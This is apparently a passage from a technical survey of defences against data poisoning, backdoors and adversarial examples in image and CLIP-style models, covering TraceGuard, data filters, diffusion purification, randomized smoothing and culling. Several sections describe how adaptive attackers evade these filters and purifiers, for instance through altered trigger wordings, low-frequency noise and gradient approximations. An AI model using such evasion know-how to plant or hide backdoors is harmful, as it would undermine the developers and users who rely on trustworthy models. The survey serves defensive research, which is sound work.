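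- **Erasure gain** is the largest improvement in neighbour support from deleting one phrase.

For the image-to-caption direction, neighbour support is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\langle e(y_i),e(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $k=10$ examples with the most similar images, and $e(y)$ is CLIP's feature vector for caption $y$. A low value means that the caption doesn't fit with those of similar pictures.

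TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It then chooses the share $p$ of the data to treat as suspicious by maximising $p\,(c-2)$, where $c$ is the difference between the average count inside and outside the suspicious set. For example, if the top 5% has a difference of 3.5, it scores $0.05\times1.5=0.075$, and if the top 20% has a difference of 2.2, it scores $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, so TraceGuard selects the smaller set. Finally, it searches for rare phrases that many suspicious examples share, or for a sharp drop in one of the measures, and redraws the set if this increases the difference.

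No single measure would have been enough. At a 5% false positive rate, phrase frequency caught all the poison from one attack and almost none from two others. Neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poison from one of those two, but only 9% from the attack that phrase frequency caught completely. For five attacks, Li and colleagues also made weaker versions with the same amount of poison. The measures moved further from their clean values as the attacks became more effective, which supports the claim that they track something the attacks depend on.

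TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poison in each of the 19 configurations. VDC, the best of the three other filters by this measure, averaged 46.9% and removed 23.0% of the clean data. To test whether TraceGuard worked only by shrinking the data set, Li and colleagues removed equal numbers of examples in other ways. The table shows attack success rates after training, averaged over three runs.

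| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random, same number | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Least typical pairs, same number | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| TraceGuard's choice | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All the poison | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

TraceGuard's choice was about as good as removing all the poison, so its success here depended on which examples it discarded.

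TraceGuard failed against ToxicTextCLIP, where it found 91.3% of the poison but left the attack success rate at 94.0%. In a follow-up test, deleting only the poison that TraceGuard had found left the rate at 79.0%, while deleting all of it reduced the rate to 1.6%. The TokenSwap attack still succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison but only 6.3% in a later single run, so some of these figures are unstable. Performance on clean inputs fell by 14 and 19 points for two attacks. Deleting only the poison reduced it just as much, so the loss of clean data was not the main cause.

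Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard worked. They had argued that poison needs a strong collective influence, which an attacker can't hide without weakening the attack. This held for BadCLIP++. Changing both images and captions reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. The argument failed for Text-Guided Backdoor. Using two alternative wordings cut detection from 100% to 12.7%, while the attack's success rate without a filter rose from 26.5% to 33.9%. After filtering, the altered attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time. These rates varied a lot between runs, but they show no sign that evading detection weakened the attack.

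The amount and mixture of the data matter too. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison when it made up about 0.3% of the data. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the amount of poison, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four nonzero rates they tried below 5%. It also found only some of the poison when the data contained several attacks, and its results changed with the choice of public network. On unpoisoned data, it discarded 5% to 10% of the data in single-source collections and 20% in a mixed one.

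### Poison that does not stand apart

Tran and colleagues regarded spectral signatures as a barrier for attackers, who would have to prevent the signatures from forming during training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows what kind of filter the defender uses can do this by designing a backdoor that still works but leaves poisoned and clean examples mixed together in feature space.

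Training doesn't require the network to separate triggered images from clean ones in feature space. The network only has to give triggered images the target label, and it can do so by placing them among ordinary members of the target class. Amplifying the trigger until it stands out is only one way to fit the poisoned data. This is a problem for every filter that relies on separation in feature space, because better statistics, such as a more accurate estimate of the clean variance, can't distinguish the two groups if the network hasn't separated them.

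### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They doubt that backdoors are a distinct category that can be detected at all.

1. Guarantees in robust statistics rely on a description of the clean data, such as how rare extreme values are.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.
3. A trigger is a feature like any other. An image either has it or lacks it, and the network uses it to predict the label.
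4. An attacker can choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a hat, and keep the labels correct. The poisoned data set could then pass for an honest one.
5. Honest data sets already contain features that work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes ImageNet classifiers tend to answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers tend to answer "deer".
6. Without further assumptions, a filter therefore has no basis for calling one feature a backdoor and another natural.

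*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds evidence for the fifth point. It identified a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that worked as a trigger in an ImageNet network trained on unpoisoned data. The patch was a fifth the size of the trigger that an attacker had planted in another network.

The argument is sound for a filter that uses only the data. If an attacker and an honest collector could have produced the same data set, the filter must treat both cases alike and will be wrong in one of them. Outside information, such as who supplied each picture, could distinguish the two cases. The fourth point is weak for crude attacks, since an honest collection is unlikely to contain hundreds of mislabelled pictures with the same red square. A filter that makes a mild assumption can catch those attacks, but not one whose trigger was chosen to violate that assumption.

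Even voting certificates are useful only if the models can vote accurately using features shared by many training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for real data, where many important features appear in only a few examples.

### Filtering by a stated assumption

Their reply is to filter by a stated assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with that feature when exactly $k$ training images have it. A higher output means a more confident prediction of the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image,

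$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The trigger only has to be stronger than other features that occur in equally many training images. The trigger has no effect on the network's output when training includes none of the poison, and it controls the output when training includes all of it, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between.

To apply this to CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data for each attack. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another. The exact search is NP-hard, so they ran a quick approximate search many times and discarded the images it selected most often, usually 10% of the data.

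The tests covered eight attack setups, including the six in the earlier table. After filtering, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in all eight, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

Another filter, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean images. It did slightly better than the strongest-feature filter in six of the setups. In the other two, both with a weaker clean-label attack, accuracy on triggered images was 82% and 71%, compared with 84% and 85% for the strongest-feature filter. Correctly labelled poison can violate this assumption, because the network may learn something true about the class from it.

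The strongest-feature assumption also failed in one setup, with 5% mislabelled poison. Models trained on half of the data already saw enough poison for the backdoor to take full effect, so adding more poisoned images changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random 30% samples instead. They noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have. Their filter also discards a fixed share of the data whether or not anyone has attacked it, so on clean data it would tend to delete examples of the strongest natural feature.

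## Purifying images before training and before prediction

A filter has to identify which examples are poisoned, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the data alone isn't enough to do that. Purification doesn't require identifying them, because the defender rewrites every example in the same way and keeps them all. But rewriting also damages details that the model could have used, which lowers its accuracy on clean data. Defenders can purify text too, for example by paraphrasing it, but most of the research is on images.

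Purification relies on a different assumption, that the harmful part of an example is more fragile than the part the model needs. This is plausible for faint pixel changes that an attacker has computed precisely, but much less so for a hat pasted onto a picture of a cat, because a method that preserves the cat will probably preserve the hat too.

### Strong augmentation

Data augmentation for images usually means random cropping and mirroring. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested whether heavier augmentation also disrupts poison. One method, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same random proportion $\lambda$:

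$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

CutMix also mixes the labels this way, but it pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other. With $\lambda=0.75$, the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture. Cutout blacks out a rectangle. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

In the first test, every image of one CIFAR-10 class carried a 4-by-4-pixel trigger. CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 36% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix often cuts the trigger apart, which forces the network to learn what the class itself looks like. Mixup made no difference, because a blended picture still contains the whole trigger.

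The second test used gradient matching, the kind of attack EPIC is meant to catch, to alter 1% of the training images. An adaptive attacker computed the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's network.

| Defence | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
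| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

CutMix and ordinary mixup did not reduce accuracy, as promised, but an adaptive attack succeeded against both in more than half of the runs. The two methods that nearly stopped the ordinary attack lowered accuracy by five or six points. Each success rate comes from only 20 runs, so the odd result that CutMix did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one is a difference of only three runs.

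### Friendly noise

An attacker who wants a picture of a frog to produce the gradient of something else, without changing any colour value by more than 16 out of 255, has to find an unusual point close to the original image. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) based their defence on the idea that a small change would move the poisoned image away from such a point.

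1. Train the network for five passes over the data, adding only random noise to the images.
2. For each image $x_i$, find the largest change that leaves the network's answer almost the same.
3. Add this fixed "friendly" noise to the image for the rest of training, along with new random noise on every pass.

The friendly noise is

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\zeta}\;D_{KL}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\Vert\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2,$$

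where $f$ gives the class probabilities and $D_{KL}$ measures how much they change. The limit $\zeta$ caps the change to any one colour value, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours large noise.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10. In the two transfer-learning attacks below, the developer trains only the last layer of an existing network.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
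|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 75% | 0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| MetaPoison | 45% | 20% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 91.7% | 31.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope (transfer) | 100% | 35% | 92.1% | 79.4% |
| Poison Frogs (transfer) | 100% | 30% | 92.1% | 79.1% |

The defence cost about two points of accuracy when the network trained from scratch and 13 in transfer learning, where a third of the attacks still worked. (Accuracy rises in the MetaPoison row only because the undefended run left out standard augmentation.)

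The optimised "friendly" noise may matter less than the method's name suggests. Against gradient matching, uniform random noise of twice the strength, without friendly noise, also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and left accuracy at 91.6%. With two other kinds of random noise, adding friendly noise kept accuracy about two points higher.

Liu and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers can't defeat the method because they would have to anticipate too many combinations of random noise. When the researchers gave the Sleeper Agent attacker both kinds of noise to practise on, its success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to about 31%, an increase roughly as large as the variation between runs. But an attacker only needs poison that survives typical noise, and attackers of other randomised defences find changes that survive the randomness by averaging over many random samples.

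### PureGen and its claim to be universal

In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call their purifiers universal because they need no information about the attack or the classifier. Each purifier uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like, to make every training image slightly more natural. One version uses an energy-based model, which assigns each image $x$ a number $G(x)$ that is low for natural-looking images. The purifier takes about 150 small steps downhill, each with a random jolt $\varepsilon$:

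$$x_{\tau+\Delta}=x_\tau-\Delta\,\nabla G(x_\tau)+\sqrt{2\Delta}\;\varepsilon_\tau.$$

In one version of PureGen, poisoned images start with a higher energy than clean ones. After about 150 purification steps, a poisoned image is closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version. The other version adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

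The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets. Bhat and colleagues also tested ordinary JPEG compression.

| Attack and data set | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, energy | PureGen, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 44% (94.8%) | 0% (90.0%) | 1% (93.0%) | 0% (90.9%) |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 44.0% (94.9%) | 1.8% (92.9%) | 1.4% (92.9%) | 1.6% (91.0%) |
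| Narcissus, CINIC-10 | 62.1% (86.3%) | 18.9% (81.1%) | 7.7% (82.4%) | 4.8% (79.4%) |
| Gradient matching, Tiny ImageNet | 26% (65.2%) | 10% (60.0%) | 2% (63.3%) | 0% (50.5%) |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer, CIFAR-100 | 98% (70.1%) | 8% (50.4%) | 6% (65.0%) | 9% (54.5%) |

These are strong results, especially against Narcissus, which got past every older filter in Pan and colleagues' tests. PureGen also worked on several other network designs and, with one partial exception, when its generative model had trained on poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, though, JPEG did almost as well, and much of the protection there seems to come from disturbing fine detail in any way. The learned purifiers were clearly better on the other data sets, although the diffusion version lost almost 15 points of accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

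Purification was less effective against stronger poison. When the attacker altered 10% of the training set, which is a whole CIFAR-10 class, and could change each colour value by 16 instead of 8, Narcissus succeeded 99% of the time without a defence. It succeeded 69% of the time after diffusion, 78% after the energy-based version, and 54% after a tuned combination of the two.

The attacks in these tests were all clean-label attacks that changed images only faintly. They all came from earlier papers, so nobody had designed them to survive PureGen. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, repeats the CIFAR-10 figures to compare them with those of a faster purifier that rebuilds images from 512 learned components. The paper uses the same three attacks. No independent test of PureGen seems to have appeared.

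Independent researchers have tested similar purifiers, with uneven results. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) studies a system that answers questions by looking up images and text in a collection to which an attacker has added misleading entries. Purifying all 335,135 images with ZIP, a diffusion-based method, reduced how often the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The rate fell by 66 percentage points when the attack relied on altered pixels, but by only 4 points when it used mismatched images and text, because there was no pixel noise to remove. Purification also lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack.

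Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) reported that their purifier, DataElixir, mitigated nine backdoors with little effect on accuracy. *SemPurify* (2026) tested DataElixir on image-generating models that contained backdoors. DataElixir reduced a score for the attacker's chosen output from 0.86 to 0.21, but it scored only 0.61 for preserving the intended content, compared with 0.78 for the paper's own method. *ECLIPSE* (2024), which uses diffusion against indiscriminate clean-label poison, found that some poisons are harder to remove with random noise than others and added a second cleaning step for what remained. A purifier with one fixed setting would therefore protect against some poisons better than others.

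### Compression and hidden gradients

Purifying test inputs is harder, because the attacker can study the purifier before choosing the noise. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the classifier's loss. Many early purifiers happened to interfere with this calculation. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. Other purifiers rebuilt the input with a generative model, and *DiffAttack* (2023) lists Defense-GAN and PixelDefend as early examples.

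These defences did well in tests largely because the attacks had no useful gradient to follow. Adversarial examples that survived the purifier still existed, and in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published ways to find them. In one, BPDA, the attacker runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function, such as one that returns the image unchanged. If the purifier is random, the attacker also averages the gradient over many runs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works on compression and blurring because they change the image so little that treating it as unchanged is a good approximation.

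The usual measure of success at test time is robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the defended model classifies correctly. In a comparison from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), PixelDefend kept 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but had only 9% robust accuracy under BPDA with averaging. On photographs of faces, a purifier based on an older type of generative model had 0% robust accuracy.

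### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, a purifier that has since become the standard example of the approach. It uses an existing diffusion model and does not change the classifier.

1. Mix the input $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$. The proportion $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1.
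2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0, removing a little of the noise at each step.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier.

With the usual noise schedule, $t^*=0.1$ gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.9. If colour values run from −1 to 1, the random noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 out of 255 can move it by at most 0.06 on this scale, so the random noise is about five times as large.

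Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But noise also hides the content of the picture, which the diffusion model then has to guess. Their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original grows with $t^*$, which sets the amount of noise. There must be enough noise to remove the attack, but with too much, the model may turn a cat into a dog. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 77.4% to 81.4%.

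The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. It tends to protect only against the kind of noise used in training. Nie and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of attack: one that limits the change to each colour value ($\ell_\infty$), one that limits the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$), and one that slightly warps the image. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ examples had robust accuracies of 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively. The purifier DiffPure, with a single setting for all three, had 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. This was the best evidence at the time that a purifier could work across different attacks, although the ideal amount of noise for DiffPure to add still differed between attacks.

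### How the measured protection fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against an attacker who knew the defence. It had 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 65.2% for the best similar network that used adversarial training without extra data. However, computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so they approximated it with the adjoint method.

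Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that approximating the purifier's gradients made the attack too weak. They instead calculated gradients directly through a shortened version of the purifier and used PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, which they averaged over random runs. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%, and that of DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero. *ADBM* (2024) calculated the gradient through every purification step and measured 45.8% for DiffPure.

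Most tests also purified the final adversarial example only once, which can understate an attack's success because a diffusion purifier gives a different output each time. Suppose an example fools the classifier on 20% of purifications. A single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer*. In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu also corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations, and robust accuracy fell below 17.2% when they counted several purifications.

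Kassis and colleagues also dispute the theory behind the defence. They prove that an attacker who follows the gradient through the denoiser, itself a neural network, in effect steers its output. The denoiser then no longer pulls images back towards natural ones. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies helped somewhat. To defeat the vote, they used low-frequency noise, smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which the denoiser has trouble separating from natural variation. Robust accuracy fell to about zero. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one doesn't have to respect the usual limit of 8 out of 255 per colour value, though it still aims to keep the image looking the same.

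The table collects results for standard diffusion purification, mostly DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*: PGD, full gradients | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues: several purifications | below 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues: low-frequency noise | about 0% |

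The defence was the same throughout, so the decline reflects better testing. Some of the original protection may also have come from randomness rather than cleaning. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed the randomness with a "deterministic" attack and concluded that the purifiers work mostly by steering away from the attacker's most effective direction and remove little of the noise.

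Newer purifiers report much higher figures. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeatedly adjust the input towards a combination of two or three denoised versions. A version denoised from a high noise level, $u_c$, has lost most of the attack but also some detail, while one from a low noise level, $u_f$, keeps more of both. With two versions, the target is

$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c),$$

so a larger $\gamma$ restores more detail. The best variant reached 88.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with 93.5% on clean images. In the same comparison, adversarially trained networks scored 65% to 66% and DiffPure 51.3%.

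That attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full purification process, the two-version variant's accuracy fell to 71.1%. Adding a model of adversarial noise raised it to 87.5%, and the combination also scored 90.1% against low-frequency noise, which reduced DiffPure to 0%. But the added model must be trained on examples of attacks, so the defence is no longer independent of them. Accuracy also depends on $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 1.5 to 3 lowered robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ noise from 87.0% to 55.8%, and the best value for $\ell_2$ noise was different.

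The two strictest of these tests used only 128 and 64 images, because attacking a diffusion purifier properly takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that ran for two days on two high-end processors, covered 64 images and left a weak diffusion purifier with a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. DiffPure's figures also held up in its developers' own tests, so researchers who want to break the defence need to test the new results. The standard benchmark, AutoAttack, may not be enough for this. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that several studies have found it too weak against diffusion defences, though the paper uses a version with full gradients for comparison.

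### Smoothing with a denoiser

Randomized smoothing also adds noise to the input, but it gives a certificate. The defender makes thousands of copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Altering the input slightly only shifts this cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds that overlap heavily must produce similar votes. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

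$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is its $\ell_2$ size. With $\sigma=0.25$, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and $p=99\%$, the radius $R$ is 0.58.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it. The proof doesn't depend on what happens after the noise is added, so the certificate still holds even if the denoiser is a neural network that an attacker could manipulate.

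The certificate covers only small changes. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255 produces a change of length 1.74, three times the radius in the example. The certificate is also slow to compute, because the defender has to estimate $p$ from samples. At a one-in-a-thousand risk of error, 100 copies support a radius of only about 0.37 and 10,000 support about 0.80, even if all the copies agree. Kassis and colleagues left certified defences out of their attacks for these reasons, and they note that a change can be longer than the radius and still be imperceptible. Attackers can't overturn smoothing's narrow guarantee, whereas DiffPure's broader claim failed under better tests.

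### Protective noise

Artists and photographers can add noise to their pictures before posting them, so that models learn little from training on them or editing tools fail on them. In this case, the developer who collects the pictures wants to purify them.

Bhat and colleagues tested purification against one such method, NTGA. A network trained on the protected pictures reached only 11.5% accuracy. JPEG compression raised this to 79.2%, and converting the pictures to greyscale raised it to 81.3%. The two versions of PureGen reached 83.5% and 85.2%, and Avatar, another diffusion purifier, reached 86.2%. Some simple methods failed, such as a median blur, which left accuracy at 28.4%. But a collector can try several methods and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on unprotected pictures. A defender who fears a backdoor can't check whether purification worked in this way, because they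 don't know the trigger.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) found that purifying a picture after release neutralises noise meant to stop diffusion models from editing it. According to *BridgePure* (2024), even limited leakage from a protection tool can be enough to break it. Like the tools against face recognition that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied, protective noise can't adapt after release. Poison in a data set that a developer has already collected can't adapt either, so purification before training has the same advantage until the developer collects new data.

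## Dropping atypical clean examples to resist test-time noise

Some researchers deliberately discard honest training examples, which poison filters do only by mistake. They argue that a model trained without atypical examples, such as badly written digits or ambiguous photographs, is harder to fool with adversarial examples at test time. Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) called this "culling" the training set in *Less is More*. The training data contain no poison, and the defender does not alter the test input, unlike in purification. Since culling requires no knowledge of the attack, it could in principle protect against many kinds of test-time noise.

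The argument for dropping atypical examples is that they can bring the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model assigns to different classes, closer to typical inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, and the model gives it the label of the nearest training example. If class A has a typical example at 0 and class B has one at 10, the boundary is at 5, and an attacker has to move the B by more than 5 to change its label. Adding an atypical but correctly labelled A at 8 moves the boundary to 9, so a change of just over 1 is enough. Deleting the example at 8 restores the wider margin, but the model will then mislabel any later A that resembles it.

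In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) cite earlier work in which pruning the training data made non-parametric classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour models, more robust. Neural networks draw their boundaries differently, but they found that the images a network struggles to learn tend to lie close to its boundary.

### Two ways to choose what to drop

Liu, Chen and Chen tested two methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. "Canonical sanitization" compares examples with standard references, in this case computer fonts. They rendered the digits of 340 fonts in three sizes and at seven angles, and trained a network on most of the resulting 71,400 images. This network classified 88% of the handwritten training digits correctly. The researchers then discarded every handwritten digit for which the network's confidence in the correct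 label fell below a threshold.

"Self sanitization" needs no references. Like the training-loss filter, it discards examples that a model trained on the full set fits badly, here digits whose correct label gets low confidence. A network gives very high confidence to most digits it has trained on, so the threshold has to be very close to 1. A threshold of 0.999 removed only 3,565 digits, while 0.9999999 removed 35,322.

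The two methods partly differed in which digits they counted as typical. As the threshold rose, 8s made up a growing share of the remaining digits under self sanitization and a shrinking share under canonical sanitization. Handwritten 8s may differ from their printed form more than other digits do.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the remaining digits and attacked them with the iterative gradient sign method, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient, as PGD does.

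| Training set | Digits left | Accuracy after five attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | 60,000 | 53.3% |
| Canonical sanitization, threshold 0.9999 | 30,618 | 82.8% |
| Self sanitization, threshold 0.9999999 | 24,678 | above 92.6% |

They also tried a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change that fools the model. It eventually fooled all the networks, but it needed larger changes when the threshold was higher.

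### Why these attacks do not settle worst-case robustness

As with DiffPure, a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps from five to 10 or 15. They describe culling as ineffective against these longer runs and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes, which is a sign of improvement, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum distance because another attack may find a closer adversarial example.

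Adding attack steps doesn't necessarily make a test reliable either. Dong and colleagues examined GAIRAT, a training method that weights some examples more than others. A network trained this way had 59.3% robust accuracy against 1,000-step PGD, but only 32.3% against AutoAttack.

Liu and colleagues also used the culled model to detect adversarial examples. They compared its class probabilities $Q$ with the original model's probabilities $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

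$$D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

If the original model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the culled model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.15. If the probabilities are instead $(0.99,\,0.01)$ and $(0.98,\,0.02)$, it is about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.01 and canonical sanitization, the detector accepted 98.4% of normal digits and flagged at least 95% of the Carlini–Wagner examples. It flagged only 32.3% of the five-step examples, though the culled model classified most of those correctly. The attacker in this test knew the culled model but didn't know that the defender would compare the two models. Liu and colleagues left testing against an adaptive attacker to future work.

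### Culling combined with adversarial training

Dong and colleagues tested culling together with adversarial training and measured the results with AutoAttack. They scored each training image by its "learning stability", the share of passes over the data in which the network classified an attacked version of the image correctly:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\{t: f_t(x+\delta)=y\}\Big|,$$

where $T$ is the number of passes, $f_t$ is the network at pass $t$ and $\delta$ is the adversarial noise. An image that the network gets right in 40 of 160 passes scores 0.25. Dong and colleagues averaged the rankings from ten training runs and called the lowest-scoring images low-quality. Many of these look ambiguous to people as well, and mislabelling alone does not explain their low scores.

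The table shows the effect of removing the lowest-quality 20% of CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its outputs differ between clean and attacked versions of an image. The noise limit shown is the one used in training, again out of 255 for each colour value. The limit in the test was always 8.

| Training | Noise limit | Robust accuracy, all data | Robust accuracy, culled | Clean accuracy, all data | Clean accuracy, culled |
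|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8 | 48.12% | 48.24% | 83.92% | 82.26% |
| PGD | 12 | 48.95% | 49.22% | 76.08% | 77.85% |
| TRADES | 8 | 48.18% | 49.35% | 81.73% | 78.16% |
| TRADES | 12 | 45.40% | 46.85% | 76.56% | 73.53% |

Robust accuracy rose in all four cases, but the smallest gain amounted to 12 of the 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy fell by two to four percentage points in three of the cases. The gain in robustness also shrank as the networks got larger, and culling made the largest one less robust. Dong and colleagues limit their claim to "certain scenarios" and advise against treating culling as a rival to other defences.

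They found stronger evidence that low-quality images contribute little to robustness. With PGD training, removing the lowest-quality images, up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, reduced robust accuracy by less than one point. Removing images at random reduced robust accuracy quickly.

One MNIST result is only weak evidence that dropping atypical examples improves robustness. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) dropped 60% of the digits and measured 70.11% robust accuracy, compared with 70.05% for the full set. Each figure averages 30 runs with a standard deviation of seven to eight points, so the difference could easily be chance. They also dropped low-loss and high-loss digits in equal numbers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing atypical ones.

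On CIFAR-10, the same rule reduced robust accuracy from 44.6% to 25.3%, while dropping 60% of the images at random reduced it to 33.5%. Even dropping only high-loss images did slightly worse than random removal, contrary to what Dong and colleagues found. The results may differ because Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the images after only a few passes through the training data, whereas Dong and colleagues used complete training runs.

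### Examples that a network can only memorise

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent direct test in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They removed the 10% of images that the network had misclassified most often during the first 90 passes, then continued adversarial training on the rest. The table gives robust accuracy under a strong automated attack, with the same noise limit in training and testing.

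| Data set | Noise limit | All data | Culled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 51.8% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 35.2% | 40.9% |
| STL-10 | 8 | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.0% | 82.7% |

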